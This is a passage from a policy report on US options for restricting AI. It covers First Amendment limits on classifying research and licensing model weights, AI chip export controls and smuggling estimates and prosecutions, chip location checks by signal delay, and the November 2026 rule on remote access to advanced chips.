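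If Mark and Scher are right, the law gives the least protection to finished models, which are the most immediately useful item, and more to the methods that make the next model cheaper to train. Barnett's proposal to restrict research into more efficient training would therefore be harder to defend in court than a rule against publishing weights.

### Secrecy and licensing face different tests

Mark and Scher expect courts to treat the classification of AI research as a classic prior restraint, because the government would be forbidding publication outright. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test that Mark and Scher take from that case, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". The government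 could rarely show this for a paper on a better training method, because other people would have to build and misuse a model before any harm occurred.

Requiring a licence to release a model would be an administrative prior restraint, which courts can uphold if it has the safeguards that the encryption rules lacked. The agency would need to apply clear standards and decide promptly, applicants would need access to a court, and the government would have to justify a refusal.

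Courts would also ask whether the rule targets the content of speech. A test of whether a model gives instructions for making a biological weapon probably does, because examiners have to judge what the model writes. The rule would then have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, which is difficult but not impossible. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve conflicts peacefully. The Court did not require proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing agency could rely on future harm too, especially if it concentrated on biological weapons instead of the more abstract risk of losing control of AI.

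| Restriction | Main test, according to Mark and Scher |
|---|---|
| Classifying AI research | Publication would surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
| Licensing model release, if the rule targets content | The rule is narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest |
| Licensing model release, if the rule is neutral about content | The rule is substantially related to an important government interest |

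Mark and Scher acknowledge an objection to treating safety tests as neutral. Safety training can have side effects, such as changing a model's political slant, so a rule aimed at dangerous conduct might also change what the model says about lawful subjects.

### The nuclear precedent

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 is the strongest precedent on the government's side. Lawyers call information about nuclear weapon design "born secret" because the act makes it secret from the moment someone produces it, even if that person has never worked for the government or seen a classified document.

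In 1979, the government relied on the act to try to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A district judge blocked publication, reasoning that a nuclear war could kill everyone and so end their right to speak. Six months later a newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government then dropped the case, and no higher court ever decided whether the judge had been right.

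Mark and Scher see the act as a model but doubt that courts would easily extend it to AI research. The judge in 1979 knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, while in September 2025 Mark and Scher could point to no comparable demonstration for AI. The government now has somewhat better evidence, such as the exploits that Claude Mythos Preview built, but it doesn't show that publishing a particular paper would cause immediate disaster.

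Secrecy slowed at least one weapons programme. In 1940, before the government required it, physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a faulty measurement, rejected graphite and turned to heavy water, but they could never obtain enough of it. Szilard, however, had to persuade only a small group of colleagues who feared the same enemy, whereas AI researchers work for competing companies in several countries, and many of them publish.

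It is also hard to tell how much the secrecy rules have contributed to the small number of nuclear states, because a country that learns how a bomb works still needs enriched uranium or plutonium. Secrecy about AI methods would similarly work best alongside control of chips.

### Why Congress would have to act

Even a licensing scheme that respected free speech could fail if no agency had the power to create it. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide questions of great economic or political significance. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws. Mark and Scher have no doubt that licensing AI models would count as a major question, and they find no existing agency with the authority to license them.

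Two existing federal powers seem insufficient for controlling the spread of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write technical standards but cannot make companies follow them. The Defense Production Act, which President Biden's 2023 order on AI relied on, lets a president secure supplies for national defence. It might allow the government to require companies to report large training runs, but it is a poor basis for forbidding them to publish a file that anyone can copy.

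Export law gives BIS more authority, though it also has gaps. A rule issued in January 2025 required licences to export the weights of some closed models but did not restrict published weights. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes BIS's explanation that the benefits of allowing publication "currently outweigh the risks posed by those models". The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to restrict access to two Anthropic models, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain".

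A new agency would also have trouble keeping up with AI. It would normally have to publish each proposed rule, invite comments and give reasons that could survive a lawsuit. A compute threshold, especially, could be badly out of date by the time it took effect. Mark and Scher note that emergency rules and rules concerning military or foreign affairs can skip the comment period. That would save time, but outsiders would have less chance to point out mistakes.

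### Recent rulings and disagreements

The most important recent ruling involves Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing firearms, including a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to people in the state who are not licensed gun manufacturers. The company sued, arguing that all computer code is speech.

The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that argument in February 2026, holding in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Anyone claiming protection must show that the code, as actually used, expresses something. Courts should consider what kind of code it is, who is communicating with whom, and for what purpose. The judges did not decide whether the gun files were speech, because the company had not explained clearly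 enough what the files communicated.

This test would make it harder for an AI company to claim that publishing weights is speech, especially if most people download them just to run the model. But the ruling binds federal courts only in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the Virgin Islands, and most leading US developers are in California. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to resolve what it describes as a split between the appeals courts. New Jersey filed its opposition on November 25 (U.S. Supreme Court, docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport*, 2026). The court has not yet decided whether to take the case.

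The digital-rights group EFF, which represented Bernstein, argued in 2026 that restricting access to AI models raises the same free-speech concerns as the encryption controls. It warned that officials can abuse export controls, especially when there are no clear standards for imposing them. In 2024 comments to the government, the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla had warned that courts might find controls on publishing weights unconstitutional.

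Other lawyers base their case on what a model writes. In *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence*, Barthold (2026) argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and that companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and decide how a model should behave. If so, a limit on who may use a model could violate the First Amendment even if the model's weights are not speech.

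Courts have barely begun to address that argument. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy, that the chatbot's output was speech. According to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the judge did let the company assert its users' right to receive that output. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so the case produced no final ruling.

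Rozenshtein accepts that users may have such a right. He notes that the government could not ban a video game merely because its object code isn't speech. But most people use AI models on a company's servers and never need the weights. If he is right, a rule against publishing weights would interfere less with users' rights than a rule cutting off API access.

### How far the comparison with encryption holds

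A competent programmer could write a strong cipher from a textbook, so the government had no scarce ingredient to control. Training a leading AI model, however, requires specialised chips, which are scarce. The failure of the encryption controls is therefore weak evidence of whether restriction can work before a model exists.

Once someone publishes a model's weights, the comparison with encryption code becomes much closer. A terabyte of weights is harder to move than four pages of code, but people can copy it just as freely. A restriction on weights therefore has to come before publication. American courts are most suspicious of restrictions on speech at that stage, so it matters a great deal whether judges treat weights as speech or as machine parts.

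Companies that keep their model weights private are more like Netscape. They are few, easy to find and likely to obey the law, so the government can influence what most customers receive. Its influence over such companies did not stop people from obtaining PGP in the 1990s, and it would not stop them from downloading a capable foreign model today.

Encryption and AI also differ in the harm they can do if they spread. Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and the Ninth Circuit's judges noted that export controls on it threatened everyone's privacy. AI help with making a biological weapon has much less defensive value, so the government would have a stronger argument for restricting it than it had for restricting Snuffle.

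A US licence requirement for publishing weights would not bind a developer in China, so foreign supply remains a problem. But that developer needs chips, which the Swiss and Belgian cipher designers did not need. Mark and Scher treat hardware as outside the First Amendment, so the US government can restrict chip exports without having to show that a chip is not speech.

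## US controls on AI chips and the problem of smuggling

Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to send the most powerful AI chips to China. Unlike encryption software, chips are physical goods that customs officers can inspect and count, and very few firms can supply the tens of thousands that a leading model needs. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 80 to 95%. It also reports that developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of the 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025 whose hardware was publicly known.

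The controls also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, software or equipment (CNAS, 2023). The US government can therefore restrict a chip that Nvidia designs in California and TSMC makes in Taiwan, even if the chip never enters the United States.

### A limit that kept moving

US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the trillions of operations it performs each second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, the standard AI chip when the controls began, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992. Its successor, the H100, has a TPP of about 15,800.

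| Date | Limit for sales to China | Effect on Nvidia's chips |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | TPP of 4,800 or more, combined with data transfer between chips of at least 600 gigabytes a second | Stopped the A100 and H100 |
| October 2023 | TPP of 4,800 or more, with lower limits for chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area | Stopped the A800 and H800 |
| April 2025 | Memory or transfer speeds that match the H20's | Stopped the H20 until that summer |
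| January 2026 | Licences possible below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory speed of 6,500 gigabytes a second | Opened the way for the H200 |

Nvidia designed new chips to comply with each rule. The 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that exceeded both of its limits, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, which transferred data more slowly but computed almost as well. Grunewald and Fist estimate that they were only 10 to 30% less capable than the versions sold elsewhere. The Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to develop V3 and R1, the models that made it famous.

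In October 2023, BIS dropped the transfer-speed test and set lower limits for dense chips, to stop companies from getting around the rule by splitting one big chip into several small ones. Nvidia responded with the H20, whose TPP of about 2,370 was just below another limit of 2,400. Its fast memory still made it good at running trained models.

All these limits applied to sales to China, but a Chinese buyer could also get chips through another country. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended chip licensing to most of the world and restricted the weights of some closed models. Eighteen close allies could have imported chips fairly freely. Most other countries would each have been capped at a total of 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Under a cap, officials don't have to identify which customers are fronts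 for other buyers, because a front can get only a share of a fixed amount.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, saying it would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. This let exporters keep sending chips to places such as Malaysia and Singapore without a licence until November 2026, when BIS began requiring one for five countries.

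In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the government would take 25% of the revenue. The H200's TPP is more than three times the limit the United States had enforced since 2022. CyberScoop pointed out that federal prosecutors were still pursuing people who had sent H200s to China without permission. These prosecutions were legally consistent with the new policy because the buyers had no licence, but the policy made it harder to explain why the chip was dangerous.

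The Commerce Department also approved H200 sales to a Chinese firm whose Beijing office appeared vacant, according to a *New York Times* investigation summarised in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling* (Mills, 2026). The firm's owners had links to an investment fund on the department's own blacklist.

As of December 2026, Nvidia can sell H200s to China under licence but not its newer Blackwell chips. The AI Overwatch Act, one of several chip bills before Congress, would write the Blackwell restriction into law for at least 18 months, so that a president could not simply lift it.

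The controls have cost Nvidia a lot of business. Mills reports that China's share of its revenue fell to 9% in the 2026 financial year, and that by May 2026 the company expected no revenue from selling data-centre chips there in the following quarter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that controls should be "extremely selective", because lost sales mean less money for American research and broad restrictions push other countries to build their own chips.

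### How many chips get through

Nobody counts smuggled chips, so Grunewald and Fist built a model. They estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000.

The model has two smuggling routes. In one, many small sellers buy chips abroad through shell companies and resell them in China. Reporters had found about 70 sellers advertising restricted chips and verified 25. Grunewald and Fist assumed there were 38 to 150, each selling 17 to 1,000 chips a month. In the other route, one to ten cloud-computing firms in South and Southeast Asia buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips each and send 40 to 99% of them on to China.

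They gave a 75% probability to small sellers being the only major route, 20% to both routes operating, and 5% to the whole framework being wrong. A computer then drew values at random from these ranges many times to produce a spread of possible totals.

A rough check shows that the estimate depends mostly on how many chips each unseen seller is assumed to sell. For small sellers, the midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale are about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month per seller, or roughly 117,000 chips a year in total. But the average in the press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected was about 200 chips per seller per year, the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 sellers would move 15,000 chips a year. Grunewald and Fist had reasons to assume higher sales, since reporters had documented single deals of more than 2,000 chips and larger operations may have escaped notice.

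Other evidence supports the higher figures. The founder of a Chinese start-up guessed in 2024 that the country had more than 100,000 H100s, none of which Nvidia could legally have sold there. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, implying a stock of around 100,000, though they warn that some of the listings were probably fake. They also acknowledge that they may have underestimated the difficulties of large-scale smuggling because they concentrated on how it could succeed.

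In 2024, smuggled chips cost only slightly more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks. If an actor's costs rise by 20% while the cost of a given capability falls sixfold a year, the delay is only about five weeks. So if the controls have held Chinese developers back, they have done so mainly by limiting how many chips those developers can get, rather than by raising the price.

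The share of China's AI compute that comes from smuggled chips may depend more on what US rules allow than on the smugglers. The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired in 2024, with a range of 1% to 40%. Much of the rest came from H20s, of which Nvidia reportedly shipped a million that year, and from Huawei's chips. On these figures, perfect enforcement would have deprived China of less compute than a tighter limit on legal sales. Smuggling probably matters more when legal sales stop.

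### What prosecutors have found

Criminal cases give firmer numbers for a small part of the trade. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges against four people in a Tampa, Florida, case. *Four DOJ Cases Trace Nvidia Chip Smuggling to China* (Dennis, 2026) reports that the group allegedly exported 400 A100s before agents stopped a shipment of 50 H200s.

In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department says they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The Dallas Express reports authorities seized over $50 million in hardware and cash.

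The largest case involves servers from Super Micro, an American company that builds computers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors allege that three men sold $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and that $510 million of these went on to China. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that one of them, a Taiwanese broker, pleaded guilty in November 2026. A Super Micro co-founder has pleaded not guilty, and a former manager remains at large. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant. On December 8, 2026, prosecutors added another man to the case and alleged that some of the diversion was on behalf of Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company, according to the Justice Department's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026).

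In October 2026 agents arrested the owner of a California technology company on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers. An FBI official said in the Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that the man had allegedly sold them to the Chinese government. In most of these cases, a company that looks legitimate buys the equipment, false paperwork hides the real customer, and the goods travel through a third country.

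Other governments have brought cases. Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people in August 2026 and allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips reached China. Singapore arrested three people in early 2025 over $390 million worth of servers. These cases matter because American investigators depend on local police to search warehouses or arrest brokers abroad.

Dennis totals the four US cases at about $974 million. In one smuggling deal that Grunewald and Fist describe, a buyer ordered 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each. At that price, $974 million would buy about 19,500 chips, roughly 4% of the more than 450,000 that Tavenner's source estimated for 2024 and 2025. The true share could be lower, since newer chips cost more. It could be higher if the estimate is too large or if investigators know of schemes they have not made public.

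### Huang's testimony

Nvidia used to play down chip smuggling. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for stricter controls, quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as having said there was "no evidence" of diversion. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted by Mollman (2026) in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

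Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls and had not knowingly diverted anything. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he also said the company was investigating Megaspeed but had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026) reports that he blamed a "very complicated" supply chain.

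Huang did not say how many chips had gone missing, which Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations considers the most important question. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that senators repeatedly asked Huang how many chips Megaspeed had received, and he found Huang's answers evasive. Huang's admission therefore confirms that smuggling happens but does not narrow the estimate of how many chips are involved.

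Nvidia may not know, because its chips usually change hands several times before they reach a user. American law also gives an exporter little reason to find out. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations, so a company that asks its customers fewer questions is less likely to learn something incriminating. BIS can impose civil penalties without proving that a company knew, but Grunewald and Fist write that it is reportedly reluctant to do so.

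### The agency and the trade

BIS had a budget of $191 million when Grunewald and Fist wrote in mid-2025. Its enforcement budget, about $55 million in 2024, had to cover exports of AI chips and many other goods with military uses to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research organisation, contrasts the agency's small staff with the trillions of dollars of economic activity it oversees.

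The servers that allegedly reached China in the Super Micro case were worth nine times the 2024 enforcement budget. Grunewald and Fist estimate that smugglers made $140 million in profit in just three cases, and that all smugglers together can probably spend more than 15 times as much on evading the chip controls as BIS can on enforcing them. In 2025, a single BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. BIS has since sent more officers abroad, but Chinese law and a US-China agreement reportedly limit its investigations inside China.

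Hiring more staff could pay for itself, because a single fine for a large smuggling case could exceed BIS's annual budget, as a $300 million penalty against the hard-drive maker Seagate did in 2023. Grunewald and Fist also want Congress to reward whistleblowers with part of the fine, as the US financial regulator already does. People who sell to a front company are often best placed to recognise it, and a reward would give them a reason to report it.

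CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposes that the government certify chip distributors and require them to use approved shipping companies, which would have to report to BIS. This might make officials' work easier because they would monitor a short list of firms instead of every reseller in Asia. It would do less to stop someone from moving a chip months after delivery.

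### Checking location by signal delay

If chips could report their location, BIS could check many more of them than its inspectors could visit. Satellite positioning works poorly inside data centres and is easy to fake, so most proposals measure how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that never leaves its hardware and sends it back. The signature shows that the reply came from that particular chip, and since the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the answer in advance. The server records the time between sending the number and receiving the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so this time sets a maximum distance:

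$$d\le\frac{ct}{2}$$

Here d is the distance to the chip, c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and t is the time the signal takes to travel there and back, which is why the formula divides by two. If a server in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The main island of Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland beyond it. Using several servers in different places can narrow the area further.

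In practice, signals in optical cables travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, and network equipment adds more delay. These delays make a chip look farther away than it is, never closer, and a smuggler can slow a reply but not speed it up. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that a chip is near the server, while a slow one may only mean a bad connection. The method needs much faster replies near the Chinese border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from China, so a server there would have to receive a reply within about a millisecond to show that the chip is not in China.

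The method would fail if somebody extracted the key and used it in another machine. It also cannot find a chip that has stopped responding, but officials would know which exporter had sold the chip and could ask the last known owner to produce it. If most of a customer's chips suddenly stopped responding, BIS would know where to send an inspector. Regular checks could also replace much of the guesswork in the smuggling estimates with a count of missing chips.

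A location check cannot show who is using the chip or what they are doing with it. A chip in a Malaysian data centre would pass the check while a developer in Beijing used it over the internet.

Nvidia already has software that tracks where chips are, and in November 2026 Bloomberg reported that the company now requires some buyers to use it, especially in Southeast Asia. But according to Mills, enrolling in the software does not automatically share the chips' location with Nvidia or the US government. A customer who wants to resell the chips could keep their location private.

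The Chip Security Act would make some form of checking compulsory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of the law taking effect, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on controlled chips that go abroad. The department could choose among several kinds, including signal-based checks and periodic visits to count the chips. According to Newsroom America, statements from the companies themselves could also be enough.

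This leaves much to the department's discretion. Rehman, who is not a lawyer, objects that periodic inspections need not be unannounced, so owners could move chips before an inspector arrives. The Super Micro case supports this worry, because prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived people who came to check the servers. If the department accepted company statements alone, the law would add little to the paperwork that smugglers already falsify.

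The bill has gained support since the spring. On the day Huang testified, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed a set of chip measures for the annual defence bill, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The negotiated text of the defence bill, released on December 8, includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the text.

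### The case that China is short of compute

Supporters of the controls can point to a large gap in hardware. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the large AI clusters it could identify, while China had about 15%. The estimate covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total, and Chinese companies have reasons to hide their clusters, so China's true share may be higher. According to Grunewald and Fist, the best chip the United States banned in mid-2025 was about seven times as good for training as the best one it allowed, and two to three times as good as the best Chinese chip.

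DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." His statement is useful evidence because, as the head of a Chinese AI company, he had little to gain from exaggerating the effect of American policy, but we can't infer from it how much better DeepSeek's models would have been with more chips.

Critics often cite DeepSeek as proof that the controls failed. Grunewald and Fist reply that DeepSeek developed its models on chips it could buy legally before October 2023. R1 is therefore better evidence about the gap in the first rule than about the rules that followed, though it shows that a good team can do a lot with slightly weaker hardware.

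### The case that the controls backfired

Opponents argue that the controls created a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Mills reports that Chinese companies had 41% of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025, while Nvidia's share fell from roughly 95% in 2022 to 55%. If Chinese customers cannot count on getting American chips, they have a reason to buy worse Chinese ones, and that revenue helps Chinese chipmakers improve.

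Market share is an unreliable measure here, however. Suppose Nvidia sells 95 chips and Chinese companies sell five. If the controls cut Nvidia's sales to seven, the Chinese share rises from 5% to about 42% without any increase in Chinese production. Chinese production has grown, but part of Huawei's supply came from abroad, which is evidence of leaks in the controls more than of Chinese manufacturing. Grunewald and Fist cite reports that TSMC made between two and three million components for Huawei's AI chips, enough for about 750,000 to 1.1 million finished chips. The US government was investigating whether this broke the rules.

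Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that the gap between US and Chinese models narrowed despite three years of restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. On OpenRouter, a service that directs users' requests to different models, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of traffic among the top models in 2026. They suggest that scarcity pushed Chinese developers to build cheaper models and give them away.

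Usage figures reflect popularity and price as well as ability. A model can attract most of the traffic because it is cheap and good enough, even if better ones exist. The figures still weaken the hope that chip controls would keep capable models out of untrusted hands, since people outside China can also download these models.

### What would have happened otherwise

Each side needs to know how China would have developed without the controls, which nobody can observe. If a Chinese open-weight model trails the American frontier by several months, the controls may have kept it from drawing level, or they may have made no difference. Chinese developers may have caught up by improving their algorithms or by distilling American models, neither of which requires many of the newest chips.

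It is just as hard to tell how much of the growth in Chinese chipmaking the controls caused, because China planned that growth before the controls existed. It announced more than $100 billion in subsidies for the industry in 2014, and its 2015 industrial strategy aimed to replace imported chips in key industries, according to CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*. So some of that 41% would have existed anyway. But Chinese AI companies had not given up Nvidia by 2022 despite the subsidies, and the controls gave them a much stronger reason to do so.

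Allowing sales of H200s to China could have come close to a natural experiment on the effect of US controls. But Beijing discouraged its companies from buying the chip, even though it was better than anything they could get at home. By November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for approval to enter the country. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China is not racing to build the most capable AI at any cost. It is equally possible that Beijing expects Washington to change its mind again and does not want Chinese companies to depend on Nvidia if it does. In either case, some of China's present shortage of compute is its own government's choice, which makes the effect of the US controls even harder to isolate.

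Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* takes a middle position, arguing that export controls can delay a competitor and raise its costs but can no longer determine who leads in AI. This view fits the evidence best. The controls very probably reduced the number of advanced chips in China, which limits how many large models its companies can train and how many copies they can run. There is much less evidence that the controls kept any particular dangerous capability out of China for long, since the cost of any given capability keeps falling.

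## Remote computing and the countries that host it

The Chinese company ByteDance, which owns TikTok, gained access to more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips without bringing any to China. The chips are in Norway, in the British company Nscale's data centre. Nscale's customer is Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore, which provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025, according to Morales (2026), *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips*.

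Nvidia cannot sell its Blackwell chips, including the B200, to China. But a developer can train a model remotely on chips that someone else owns. An engineer in Beijing can upload a training program and data, run the program for weeks on B200s in Norway, and download the finished weights. A terabyte of weights takes a little more than two hours to download over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

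### Why earlier rules missed rented chips

US export controls cover goods, software and technical knowledge, and renting out remote access to a computer does not obviously transfer any of these. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this gap to a January 2009 advisory opinion in which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations. BIS repeated this conclusion in 2014.

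Later chip rules closed only part of the gap. A company headquartered in China needed a licence for advanced chips even to install them in Malaysia, but a Malaysian company could buy the same chips without a licence and rent them to the Chinese company. The national caps in President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule would have indirectly limited such rentals, but the Trump administration never enforced them.

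The law is still not fully settled. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), writes that the new rule makes "contestable" assertions about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. Companies that relied on the 2009 opinion have reason to contest those assertions.

### What the November 2026 rule requires

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), took effect on November 19. It applies to companies that have their headquarters or their ultimate parent's headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know the data centre will provide these companies with a "significant volume" of computing power. BIS decides applications case by case.

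The licence requirement still applies to the chip rather than the rental contract. It covers shipping a chip from the United States, moving it between foreign countries and transferring it within one. Changing what the chip is used for counts as a transfer. A data centre in Johor that bought chips to serve Malaysian banks and later offers them to a Chinese AI company may therefore need a licence, even though the chips have not moved. According to Morrison Foerster, the rule also covers American chips built into foreign-made servers and binds later owners who had no part in the original sale.

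In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it when a company deliberately avoids finding out. A supplier that suspects its customer is a front therefore cannot protect itself by asking no questions. The test does protect a supplier that made reasonable checks and was deceived, so a customer that hides its identity well enough can still get access to computing.

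Computing power counts as significant above 12,000,000 TPP. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones, whose networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as one system. Otherwise, an operator could stay under the limit by putting 700 chips in each of ten neighbouring buildings and calling them separate data centres. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest.

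Data centres that provided more than this before the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. If they continue without one, they "face future export restrictions". The threat matters more to an operator that wants to buy more American chips than to one that already has all it needs.

The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that an app shows its users. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance. But the chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so the operator has to know both who its customer is and what the customer is running.

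A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, no matter who will use them. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. BIS cites an unacceptable risk of diversion, but Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) points out that the rule gives no country-by-country evidence of that risk. Norway is not on the list, so whether a sale to Nscale there needs a licence depends on the rule about Chinese customers.

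The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the remote access rule that BIS has to enforce, according to BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS." The government put the rule into force before inviting comments, so data centre operators could point out practical problems only afterwards.

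### What 12 million TPP can do

An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 15,824, so it takes about 758 of them to reach the limit. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion, for a TPP of 36,000, so it takes about 333. At 36,000 each, ByteDance's 2,000 chips in Norway have a combined TPP of about 72 million, six times the limit.

Dividing the limit by 16 bits gives the number of operations that a cluster of either chip can perform. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so suppose that they achieve 40% of their maximum speed. The time they need to perform 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 order, is then:

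$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4\times\left(12{,}000{,}000/16\right)\times10^{12}}\approx3.3\times10^{8}\ \text{seconds}\approx10.6\ \text{years}$$

The answer is the same for H100s and B200s, because TPP measures how much work the chips can do, not how many there are. The newer B300 is slightly different. Its TPP of up to 60,000 comes from very fast arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, so about 200 B300s reach the limit, but they would take nearly 18 years to do the same work on 16-bit numbers. Because BIS set the limit in TPP rather than at 760 chips, better chips do not loosen it.

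Better algorithms loosen the limit. If the computation needed to train a given model falls sixfold each year, a model that needed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in late 2023 now needs about 5 × 10<sup>23</sup>. The table shows how long training runs of different sizes would take on an H100 or B200 cluster at the limit. Training on 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast, halves the time.

| Training run | 16-bit numbers | 8-bit numbers |
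|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | 10.6 years | 5.3 years |
| 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 13 months | 6 months |
| 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 19 days | 10 days |

A Chinese company that stays under the limit cannot train a very large model in any useful time, but in less than three weeks it can train a smaller model as capable as a much larger one from three years earlier. The limit does even less to stop someone from running an existing model. A leading model runs on a small cluster of chips, so 758 H100s could run dozens of copies at once.

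A company could also rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators, all of them under the limit. It would struggle to train one large model this way, because the chips would have to exchange updates constantly, and connecting the sites would probably make them count as linked. It could still run ten separate experiments or serve many users. The rule is therefore much better suited to slowing the leading Chinese developers than to keeping an existing capability away from criminals.

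### What Chinese developers expect to lose

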